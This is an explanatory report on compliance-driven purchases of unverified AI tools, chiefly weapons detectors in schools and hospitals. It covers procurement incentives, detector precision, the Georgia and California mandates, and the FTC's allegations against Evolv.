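# When compliance mandates drive adoption of AI tools nobody has verified

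## What is a compliance purchase of unverified AI, and how can one recognise it?

In a compliance purchase of unverified AI, an organisation buys a tool mainly to show that it has met a legal duty, though only the seller has tested the tool and the buyer has no way to test it. For example, a state orders its schools to screen for weapons at the door, and a school district buys an AI scanner without being able to tell whether it makes pupils safer. Hospitals, child-protection agencies and small local governments can end up in the same position. The pattern also matters for wider AI policy, because governments have begun to place safety duties on the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and those duties may create demand for products sold as a way to comply.

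A purchase fits this pattern when the buyer has a compliance duty to meet but cannot evaluate the tool, and no independent evidence shows that the tool works. A wealthy hospital that runs its own trial before signing a contract does not fit, and neither does a school that installs a well-tested smoke alarm because the fire code requires it.

The duty may be a product mandate or an outcome duty. A product mandate requires a specific kind of technology, such as a weapons detector at every entrance. An outcome duty requires a result or a process, such as a safe building or a yearly risk assessment, and lets the institution choose how to meet it.

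The typical buyer is an institution that can afford a product but not the staff or trials needed to evaluate it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build their own AI tools. Employees in cities without AI standards often did not know what to ask a vendor, and those who did ask could not always interpret the answer. One privacy specialist's department requested a performance figure but could not tell whether it was good. Ordinary software reviews covered security and ease of use but did not typically check whether the system did what the vendor promised. The sample leans towards large cities, and evaluation is probably harder for small ones. Still, some employees measured a tool's performance themselves, and one turned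 a vendor away for withholding basic performance data, so a buyer's inability to evaluate AI has to be established case by case.

A tool is unverified if no party independent of its seller has tested its claimed effect in conditions like those in which it is used. A vendor's own study is some evidence, but neither it nor an independent test in a very different setting makes the tool verified. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detection system works, in schools or elsewhere.

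Lawmakers who require unverified AI tools often assume that the tools work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, the press and policymakers tend to ask whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it provides any benefit. The paper predates the current generation of models, and its general picture of what AI can do is out of date. Its question is still relevant, because a product built on a very capable model can still fail at a particular school's entrance. Official thinking now partly reflects this concern. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces a taxonomy of AI functionality failures and counts misleading advertising as a possible source of harm.

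### Five grades of link between duty and purchase

An organisation can have a compliance duty and buy an AI tool without the duty having caused the purchase. The table grades the link between the two at five levels, from tightest to loosest, and lists the records that would place a case at each.

| Grade | Link between duty and purchase | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawmakers name the technology | The text of the law, with no other lawful way to comply |
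| 2 | Lawmakers fund a specification that few products meet | Grant terms; a count of the firms that qualify; lobbying records |
| 3 | Buyers read a vague duty as requiring the technology | Board minutes or legal advice citing the duty, beside a law that never mentions the product |
| 4 | Lawmakers set an outcome or a deadline, and the product is the cheapest visible answer | Price comparisons; a rush of orders before the deadline; other institutions that complied by other means |
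| 5 | The duty is only background, and fear or marketing drives the purchase | Orders that came before the duty, or that followed a shocking event or a sales campaign; similar orders where no duty applies |

Recognising grade one depends on the wording of the law. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island were considering bills in March 2026 that would require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Most of the debate in Georgia concerned AI systems, but the state's bill would also let schools use ordinary metal detectors or hand-held wands. A district that bought an AI scanner under such a law could attribute its decision to screen to the law, but not its choice of AI. Some of Georgia's largest districts already had AI scanners while the bill was pending, so the bill cannot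 have caused those purchases.

One can recognise grade two by counting the eligible sellers. Fortune (2024) reported that ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in camera footage, appeared to be the only firm that qualified for state firearm-detection programmes under laws enacted in Michigan and Utah in 2023, and under bills that had passed in Florida and Iowa. Missouri's legislature had just approved $2.5 million in matching grants under a bill that Fortune described as geared toward the same company. Grants put less pressure on schools than a mandate does, because schools can decline them, but a school that wants the money effectively has only one company to buy from.

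Grades three and four differ in what the buyer believes the law requires. In a grade three case, a statute might require schools to "monitor" what pupils do online, and a principal concludes that only AI software can satisfy it. In a grade four case, a statute might give every town two years to make its website usable by blind residents, and a town clerk who knows that several methods would comply picks a cheap add-on because rebuilding the site costs more. Purchase orders will look the same in both cases, so one needs the minutes, the emails or the lawyer's memo to tell them apart. If the agency that enforces the monitoring statute has told schools that they need the software, the interpretation is no longer the buyer's own, and the case moves up towards grade one.

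A purchase by the school district in Utica, New York, may belong in grade five. The district installed a $4 million scanning system across 13 schools, mostly with public funds, The Intercept (2023) reported. The chief executive of Evolv, the seller, had repeatedly claimed that the scanners look for the signatures of every gun, bomb and large tactical knife. Unless the district's records tied the purchase to a legal duty, marketing and fear would better explain it.

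Timing is the most useful clue but also the easiest to misread, because a shooting can prompt both a law and a purchase. The purchase then follows the law without resulting from it. The killings at Apalachee High School in September 2024 led to many new safety measures in Georgia, and the sponsor of the detection bill represents the school's district. A better test compares similar institutions with and without the mandate. A rough version is already possible. By early 2026 Evolv counted more than 1,500 school buildings using its scanners, but the three states' bills had not yet become law, so they do not explain those sales.

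### What verifying a tool involves

Verification has three levels. Laboratory accuracy is how often a tool gives the right answer on examples collected for testing. Field accuracy is how often it does so in working conditions, with real crowds, badly placed cameras and tired staff. Outcome evidence shows whether fewer people get hurt where the tool is in use.

An AI tool can do well in laboratory tests and still fail in use. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. In January 2025, a camera system at a Nashville high school missed the gun in a fatal shooting because the weapon never came into view of the cameras running the software, a failure that no laboratory score would have predicted.

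Radiology has worked out this ladder in more detail than most fields. Its standard scheme, from 1991, starts with technical feasibility and diagnostic accuracy, then covers a tool's effects on doctors' decisions and patients' health, and ends with costs to society. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a level for local conditions, since results from one hospital may not hold at another. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used the 1991 scheme to grade 173 AI products on the European market as of March 2023. All had the certificate European law requires. Two-thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper about them, but only 31% had evidence that went beyond accuracy. Of the 421 papers added since an earlier count in 2020, 45% were independent of the vendor. Certification requires clinical evidence, but that evidence is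 not public, so a hospital checking a product has to rely largely on published papers.

Evidence at the upper levels does exist, and a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening gives an idea of what it takes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers find tumours. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening if, in the worst plausible case, its rate was at most 20% higher than the standard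 rate, and the result was 18%. AI screening was therefore no worse by that standard, but the trial did not show that it prevented interval cancers. Interval cancers are a less direct measure of harm than deaths, but a much more direct one than a score on stored images, and they reflect how the software and radiologists perform together.

Few safety tools could go through a trial like that. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women to study an event that affected fewer than two in every 1,000. School shootings are so much rarer that a trial with shootings as its outcome would be close to impossible, so it would be unreasonable to demand that kind of evidence before any school buys a detector. But an independent tester can check field accuracy by carrying dummy weapons past a scanner on an ordinary school morning and counting the alarms.

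With general-purpose AI too, good test results may not show that a system is useful in practice. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by the end of 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where strong benchmark scores did not lead to real-world usefulness. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun to try a broader approach. In a pilot it described (NIST, 2025), evaluators combined tests of the model with deliberate attempts to make it fail and trials by ordinary users.

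### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

Vendors tend to advertise accuracy, and accuracy can mean several things. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a tool flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real cases, and for the guard who has to respond to an alarm it is the number that counts. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a statistical review, gives the formula under precision's medical name, positive predictive value:

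precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

In an invented example, 10,000 people walk through a district's scanners, and one carries a weapon. The scanners have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average they produce 0.9 true alarms, because they catch the one weapon nine times in ten. They also flag 5% of the 9,999 harmless people, which makes about 500 false alarms. Precision is therefore 0.9 ÷ 500.85, or about 0.18%, which means roughly one alarm in 556 is real.

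A more sensitive scanner would hardly help, since even with perfect sensitivity only one alarm in 501 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would help more, raising the share to about one in 112. For half the alarms to be real, though, the scanners could flag no more than about nine in every 100,000 harmless people. The difficulty is that weapons are so rare. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the same is true of disease. The rarer a condition is, the less likely a positive result is to be correct, even if the test itself has not changed.

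The 5% is invented but plausible. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that when New York's police tried Evolv scanners in the subway for 30 days in 2024, they performed 2,749 scans and had 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%. That rate is useful field evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many guns, if any, the scanners missed.

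People easily mix up these numbers. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate-cancer test that comes back positive for about 86% of men who have the disease. It is a mistake to conclude from this that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer. A school board that hears "90% detection" can make the same mistake about a scanner, even if the vendor has said nothing false.

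A detector with low precision can still be useful. If an alarm means that a guard looks in a bag for ten seconds, 500 false alarms may be acceptable for a good chance of stopping one gun. False alarms are much harder to justify when they bring armed police, as happened in October 2025 when a system near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm. Staff can lower a scanner's sensitivity to get fewer false alarms, but the school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad that they then risk missing the guns and knives they bought it to find.

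### "Unproven" and "shown not to work"

A tool is unproven if nobody has run the tests that would settle whether it works, which is different from having failed a suitable test. Critics and headline writers often confuse the two. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, reached a settlement that bars Evolv, a maker of weapons scanners, from making "unsupported claims" about its products. The settlement concerns the evidence behind the company's advertising and does not establish how many weapons the scanners miss. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing.

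Single failures need the same care. A knife that gets past a scanner disproves a claim that the scanner catches every knife, but a buyer can't use it to work out whether the scanner catches 95% of knives or 30% without knowing how many people carried through. A single success, such as finding a loaded handgun in a backpack, has the same limit.

The two verdicts also call for different responses. An unproven tool needs a test, and a buyer might reasonably use it in the meantime if it is cheap and its mistakes do little damage. A tool that has failed a fair test needs to be fixed or dropped. Whether a compliance purchase counts as unverified, though, depends on the evidence that existed on the day the buyer signed. A scanner that passes an independent trial three years later was still unverified when the school bought it.

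## Why would an institution buy a tool that nobody has tested?

Buying an untested tool can be the cheapest way to deal with a safety duty, even when everyone involved is honest and competent. This is largely because inspectors, in practice, check whether a system is in place rather than whether it works. An inspector who visits a school can count the scanners at its doors and read the contract in the office. Finding out how many knives get past those scanners would take far longer, and few inspectors have the time or training.

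Penalties also depend on whether a school has a scanner. A school can pass its inspection with a useless one, but without one it may fail or lose a grant, and after an attack its principal would have to explain to parents, and perhaps to a court, why the door was unguarded. The buyer therefore gets the legal benefit on the day the equipment arrives, whether or not it ever detects anything.

A school that tested the scanner first would spend its own money and staff time on a result that every other school could use. A company that spends a year making its scanner better at finding knives can't easily prove the improvement to a buyer who can't measure it. A certificate or a ready-made report for the inspector is much easier to show, so companies have more reason to compete on those.

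### The costs for one buyer and for a hundred

A hypothetical school district illustrates how strong the incentive to buy an untested tool can be. A product that would satisfy the inspector costs $25,000. Going without it would cost the district an expected $40,000 in penalties and lost grants, and testing it properly would cost $150,000.

| What the district does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Goes without | $40,000 |
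| Buys untested | $25,000 |
| Pays for its own trial, then buys | $175,000 |
| Splits the trial with 99 other districts, then buys | $26,500 |

The district buys without testing and comes out $15,000 ahead. If it had to pay for its own trial first, accepting the penalties would cost less. Because of the penalties, it would also pay up to $40,000 for any product the inspector accepts, however badly it works.

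Splitting the trial would cost each district only $1,500, but a district would save even that if the other 99 paid and it could read the result for free. Somebody would also have to organise the group and repeat the trial whenever the vendor changed the software.

Even a cheap trial is useful to a buyer only if the result could change what it buys. Suppose only one product satisfies the inspector, and the trial shows that it doesn't work. The district would lose $40,000 without the product, so it still buys it. Suppose instead that two products satisfy the inspector at the same price, but only one works, and that one would spare the district $60,000 in harm. A district that picks blindly gets $30,000 of that benefit on average, and a trial that identified the right product would add the other $30,000. One district would not spend $150,000 on that trial to gain $30,000. Five districts sharing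 the cost would break even, and a hundred would gain $3 million between them for the same $150,000. Shared testing is therefore most valuable where buyers have a choice of products, or where the inspector takes the result into account.

Compliance alone gives the district no reason to buy if inspections are so rare, or fines so small, that going without the tool costs less than $25,000 on average. A purchase in that case needs another explanation.

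### Four theories and their predictions

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example is used cars. Suppose their quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer expects one to be worth 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades.

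Akerlof's model thus predicts low quality and a shrinking market. It contains no legal penalties, but one is easy to add. Suppose each buyer gains an extra 0.25 from owning a product that satisfies an inspector, whatever its quality. At a price of 1, the average product is worth 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 to the buyer. Trade resumes, but only in the worse half of the products. An extra 0.5 would bring the better products back too, at a higher price, though buyers still couldn't tell them from the bad ones. A legal duty can therefore sustain trade without helping buyers find a product that works.

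Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. These suit some goods better than others. A guarantee on a refrigerator is valuable because the owner notices when it breaks, but the owner of a weapons detector may go for years without learning that it misses knives.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many procedures and techniques because society regards them as proper, and that doing so helps them survive whether or not the techniques work. They wrote of accepted techniques that "their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs for legal protection whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic forecast that nobody in the company reads or believes, but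 that managers can cite after a failure to show they acted prudently.

An organisation that depends on such displays has a reason to shield them from scrutiny. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting gap between official structure and daily work *decoupling*, and they predicted that these organisations would try to minimise inspection and evaluation. A school district that hasn't tested its scanners because of the cost should accept a free test, but one that uses them to display responsibility may well refuse, because a bad result would destroy the protection it paid for. The 1977 article offers propositions for others to test, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling is bad for society overall. They thought the good faith it depends on might even make organisations more effective in the long run.

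In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field come to look alike partly because they imitate each other. When managers don't understand a technology well, or aren't sure what they want from it, they copy organisations that seem successful. A district that can't evaluate scanners can still see what the respected district next door has bought. If this theory is right, purchases should cluster among neighbours and among clients of the same consultants, and the first buyer's choice should influence later buyers far more than the evidence behind it justifies.

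In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman examined how American employers responded to civil-rights law. The law forbade discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. They responded by setting up visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which could show attention to the law without much change in how managers hired and promoted. In later work she argued that courts came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance. Her theory predicts that institutions will make more symbolic purchases of safety tools where their duty is vague. It also predicts that a popular product can gradually come to define the duty, so that buying it goes from one of several ways to interpret the duty to something close to a requirement.

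### What sellers disclose and buyers check

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the FactSheet, a form designed to help public buyers judge AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to answer the form's 23 open questions about matters such as training data and performance. The researchers analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in the public sector.

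Of the 39 sheets, 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those referred to a way of measuring performance. Vendors that gave figures often described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Vendors did much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 sheets received the top score on that point.

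The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them partly as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the product. Vendors also feared that competitors would get technical details through public-records requests, so a missing result doesn't prove that the vendor never ran a test. Either way, a buyer who has only the sheet doesn't have the result. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a sheet is complete. Its reviewers, like the inspector, can more easily see that a box is filled in than whether the text is true.

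Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and can't see what went into it. Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, who know which cars are bad, some AI vendors may know little more than their customers do. In his model, if buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects average quality, so an untested product can sell without anyone hiding anything. However, most of the vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed said they supported stricter evaluation, often because it would set their products apart.

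Without performance results, agencies often rely on security and management audits, such as those for SOC 2 reports or ISO certification. A vendor can pass one by protecting its customers' data, even if its software gives wrong answers.

Purchasing rules can remove even these checks. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city staff and found that AI purchases can bypass the ordinary review. Staff can often buy cheap tools on a government purchasing card. Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed, often without renegotiating its terms, so imitating other governments is also administratively easy. In one city, officials had little oversight of purchases below a five-figure sum, so the invented district's $25,000 product might never be reviewed.

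A city that wants to test a product may have to sign the contract before it can use the system. Reviewers in some cities had no power to block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating systems themselves after deployment, while seven thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. One department had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them.

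More paperwork won't necessarily help. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined a Canadian government directive and a World Economic Forum guide, spoke to officials who had seen them in use, and had a Harvard laboratory look for ways to satisfy the guide's wording while defeating its purpose. They found that a checklist helps an expert remember things but doesn't turn a generalist into an expert. A vendor might show that its tool for predicting reoffending is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. The tool could still be discriminatory if its mistakes label Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk, but a reviewer has to know to ask about this. Zick and colleagues warned that reviewers without that knowledge may judge whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than whether it is satisfactory.

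*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports on Paige Nong and her team's analysis of survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. In 2023, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients would get worse. Of these, about 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that had more money and built their own models were more likely to test them. Rural hospitals and others with few resources tended to buy models off the shelf.

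Institutions that can better afford testing do more of it, which fits the argument from cost. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists researchers' suggested reasons for skipping tests, which include expense and a lack of technical skill, but also a belief that nobody requires testing. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. These figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and what a hospital counts as an evaluation may be anything from a careful trial to a quick look at past cases.

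The hospital figures are weaker evidence that duties drive adoption. About half of the hospitals with predictive models used them for scheduling, which has little to do with safety law. Institutions evidently buy AI without testing it even when no duty pushes them to buy it.

### Would institutions have bought the tools anyway?

The rival explanation is that institutions would buy untested tools even if nothing required them to. After a school shooting, parents want to see something change within weeks. The school board can't show them that the risk of an attack has fallen, so it buys a machine they can see at the door. A salesperson offers a demonstration and help applying for a grant, which exists because the company's lobbyists have been talking to legislators. Those legislators answer to the same frightened voters and may also pass a mandate, but under this explanation repealing it would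 change very little.

Only Edelman's theory depends on a legal duty. The other three fit this story as well as they fit the first one. Meyer and Rowan counted public opinion, as well as the law, among the pressures on organisations. Organisations can also imitate each other without a statute, and buyers can struggle to judge quality in any market.

Hospitals again show how quickly AI can spread without a mandate. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. That was faster than the spread of electronic health records between 2011 and 2014, which the federal government supported with large payments. The comparison with safety tools is imperfect, because the most common use was software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's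 notes. A doctor can judge the draft on the spot and see the time saved the same day, while a guard beside a weapons scanner gets no such feedback about the knives it misses.

The rival explanation is probably right about some purchases, and both explanations can be true of the same purchase. But they make different predictions, so comparing similar states can show how much each explains. Suppose the share of schools with scanners rises from 10% to 40% in states that introduce a duty and from 10% to 30% over the same years in states that do not. If the share would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, the duty accounts for 10 of the 30 points, and fear, marketing and other common causes account for the rest. Researchers would have to separate mandates from grants, because if a state passes both at once, the grant money could explain the whole difference.

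A size limit in the law would allow a cleaner test of whether the duty drives purchases. If a duty covers only schools with at least 500 pupils, schools with 490 and 510 pupils still hear the same news and sales pitch. A jump in purchases at 500 would suggest that the duty caused it, unless a grant uses the same cut-off. Renewals can also help show why institutions bought the product. When a duty lapses, those that bought it for compliance can be expected to let their contracts run out, while those that bought it out of fear can be expected to keep it for as long as the fear lasts.

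A duty could also do harm without causing any extra purchases. A district that would have bought a scanner anyway might have tested it first, or asked harder questions, if an inspector's approval had not settled the matter. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often institutions test tools they bought under a duty with how often they test similar tools they bought freely. Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues sorted purchases this way. Offering free trials to both groups would help show whether cost keeps buyers from testing or whether some would rather not know the results.

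## Do the AI weapons detectors bought under school and hospital security duties work?

In early 2026, Undark found no independent study of AI weapons detectors, so the evidence comes mostly from a regulator's complaint, a police trial and reports of individual incidents. This evidence contradicts the strongest sales claims, but it can't show whether the new scanners are better or worse than the metal detectors they often replace. Buyers need that comparison because the main security duties on schools and hospitals either don't specify the equipment or can be met with an ordinary metal detector.

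### What the law requires of schools and hospitals

Georgia already required school safety plans when its legislators took up weapons detectors in 2026. A duty to plan is an outcome duty because a school can write locked side doors and a police officer into its plan without mentioning AI. After the Apalachee shooting, legislators also drafted a broader school-safety bill, which was nearly 60 pages long and included standards for physical safety infrastructure, according to WABE's *2025 Gold Dome Bill Tracker*.

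California's earlier rules on workplace violence similarly told hospitals to keep weapons out, with detection devices as one option among others, as California Workplace Law Blog's *Assembly Bill 2975 California Passes Amendments to Healthcare Workplace Violence Prevention Requirements* (2024) explains. Assembly Bill 2975, which the governor signed in September 2024, took away much of that choice. According to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2975* (2024), the state's workplace-safety standards board has until March 1, 2027 to adopt a standard requiring hospitals to have devices that automatically screen a person's body at the main public entrance, at the emergency department, and at the labour and delivery entrance if the public can reach it separately. Hospitals will have at most 90 days to comply once the board adopts the standard.

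Most hospitals aren't allowed to rely on hand-held wands alone. The exceptions are small and rural hospitals, hospitals for long-term care or rehabilitation, and entrances where a larger device would break the building code. The excepted hospitals still have to screen people, but a guard with a wand is enough. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, describes these hospitals as exempt from automated screening.

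The statute specifies a device's purpose but sets no standard for how well it must work. A hospital's policy has to include technology "designed to screen and identify" objects that can kill or seriously injure. A scanner designed to find knives fits that description even if it misses half of those carried past it. The board could add a minimum detection rate when it draws up its list of acceptable devices, but the law doesn't require it to.

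Cal/OSHA, which drafts the standard, released a discussion draft on September 14, 2026 and took comments until October 12. Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Draft Would Require Weapons Screening at California Hospitals* (2026) reports that the draft lists walk-through metal detectors, X-ray systems and AI-assisted weapons detection among the technologies hospitals could use. A hospital could therefore comply without buying AI. The draft would also cover personal belongings and every unrestricted entrance, which looks broader than the statute's requirement for body screening at three entrances. When comments closed, the board had less than five months left to adopt a final version.

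Hospitals objected to the bill from the start. The California Hospital Association (2024) argued in April of that year that a universal requirement ignored differences in local risk and might frighten patients away from care. In a July letter, it added that the limit on wands would remove a cheap and effective method, but it cited no test of wands. It also said that hospitals without the space or money for a standalone device would be unable to comply, and asked legislators to exempt rural hospitals or give them more time. By late August, Dean (2024), the association's vice-president for state advocacy, wrote that amendments had given hospitals enough flexibility for the association to become neutral. But the association's *2026 Legislative Wrap Up* calls the draft regulations "misguided".

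The concern about cost is reasonable. Some detectors cost more than $1 million to install, according to Hospital Council's *When Good Policy Meets Hospital Reality*, and staff who are not health care providers must run them whenever the entrance is open. An emergency department never closes, so staffing one post at its entrance takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers. The law provides no money for this. A product that promised to cut those hours would be very attractive to a hospital administrator, even at a much higher purchase price.

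Nurses had their own reasons to support the bill. In *AB2975 "Secure Hospitals for All" CA Assembly Passes Legislation to Improve Hospital* (2024), SEIU 121RN welcomed metal detectors at the main entrances and a rule that trained security officers, not health workers, search patients' belongings. That rule helps nurses whichever detector the hospital buys, because they no longer have to check patients' bags for weapons.

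### Georgia's failed mandate

Georgia came close to imposing a similar duty on every public school. Its House of Representatives passed House Bill 1023 by 151 votes to 11, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia bills*. The House committee's text, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023*, would have required a weapon detection system at all main points of entry from July 2027, using "electronic, visual, or analytical means". A Senate committee's March rewrite, also published by the General Assembly, moved the date to January 2028 and added "olfactory, or other means", which would seem to allow trained dogs.

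Neither text named AI or set a detection rate, and both appear to have allowed software that looks for visible guns on camera. WABE's *2026 Gold Dome Bill Tracker* reports that the sponsor, Representative Chuck Efstration, said some detection systems need no manpower. An Apalachee student told senators that the attacker had walked through the front doors with the weapon concealed. A school could have complied by installing software that would not have detected that gun at the door.

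Most of the dispute was about money. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *School safety bills scarce in 2nd Ga. legislative session since Apalachee shooting* (2026) reported that the bill set aside no funding and that Efstration said schools could use their annual state security grants of roughly $50,000 each. Many districts were already spending that money on school police. In Cobb County, which has 109 schools, the grants come to about $5.5 million a year, and the assistant superintendent, Gretchen Walton, said detection "can only be made possible with appropriate funding". Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026) put the price at $10,000 or more per system, not counting the cost of staff to run the checkpoints and search bags. House budget writers proposed borrowing another $50 million for grants.

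The Senate tabled the bill on March 31 and it died on April 2, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026). WSB-TV confirmed after the session's last night that districts would not have to install detectors. Governor Brian Kemp later cut school safety grants as part of more than $300 million in vetoes and other budget reductions, according to *Education Policy*, a page from the education advocacy group IDRA.

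### Grants that fit one product

Other states have steered schools towards AI through grants. Fortune reported in 2024 that Kansas legislators had offered up to $5 million for gun-detection software. The software had to be patented, be in use in at least 30 states, hold a federal designation as "qualified anti-terrorism technology", and recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm and 2,000 permutations. ZeroEyes, which appeared to be the only company to qualify in several states, had itself promoted these criteria to the legislators.

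None of the conditions measures the software's detection rate. A patent shows that an invention is new, and the 30-state rule excludes young companies even if their software is good. The number of firearm types shows how finely the software classifies guns, but a school needs to know how often it detects one on a badly lit corridor camera.

The federal designation comes closest to a mark of quality. Congress created it in the SAFETY Act of 2002 because lawmakers feared that the risk of huge lawsuits would deter companies from selling anti-terrorism products. If an act of terrorism leads to claims over a designated product, the Act caps what the seller can owe, normally at the amount of insurance the Department of Homeland Security requires the seller to carry. The department considers evidence that a product is effective. The Act also provides a higher level, called certification, for products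 the department finds will perform as intended and are safe to use.

A school can't learn from a designation how many guns the product misses or how many false alarms to expect on a normal morning. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant, and the department doesn't have to test the product in a school before designating it. The legal protection applies only to acts of terrorism, and many school shootings may not qualify. A legislator who requires the designation for a grant is therefore using a limit on the seller's liability as a test of quality.

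### How the two kinds of detector work

Walk-through scanners such as Evolv's Express check people for hidden weapons as they pass between two upright sensors. The sensors' low-frequency electromagnetic fields penetrate clothing and bags, and software uses each object's material, size and shape to classify it as a possible weapon or not. A screen then shows staff where on the body to search. Ordinary metal detectors use the same kind of field, but the AI is supposed to distinguish a gun from a bunch of keys, so that pupils can keep walking without emptying their pockets.

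Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that runs on a building's existing security cameras. It labels the objects in each frame, such as a person, a dog or a possible gun, and sends suspicious images to a human reviewer, who can alert the police. The process reportedly takes less than five seconds. The reviewer can stop a false alarm but can't catch a gun the software missed. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

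Camera software can detect a gun only once it is in view, and by then the attack may have begun. At Antioch High School in Nashville, the attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds. An alert within five seconds might have brought help sooner, but the police would still have needed time to get there.

### What happened with the scanners

The most detailed allegations about a scanner come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said in 2024 that Evolv had deceived customers by advertising that its Express scanner would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC also disputed the company's claim that the scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business at the time, and more than 800 of them had the scanners.

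In one incident in the complaint, from October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm, as seems likely, a school of 1,000 pupils would have 500 needless searches every morning, which would take one guard about 83 minutes at ten seconds each.

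In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company said the setting would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts and other measures so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said this made the system more like a traditional metal detector, which costs less. No court has tested these allegations, but Evolv's advice seems inconsistent with a promise to save labour.

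The settlement let certain school customers cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Blad reports that Evolv offered 65 districts this option and five took it. Some of the other 60 were probably satisfied with their scanners. Others may have stayed because they would have needed to buy and staff a replacement, or because they did not want to tell parents that they were removing a security device. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict the last motive, but the number of cancellations doesn't show how many districts had it. Utica, where a student brought a hunting knife through the scanners in 2022, replaced those at its high school with traditional metal detectors.

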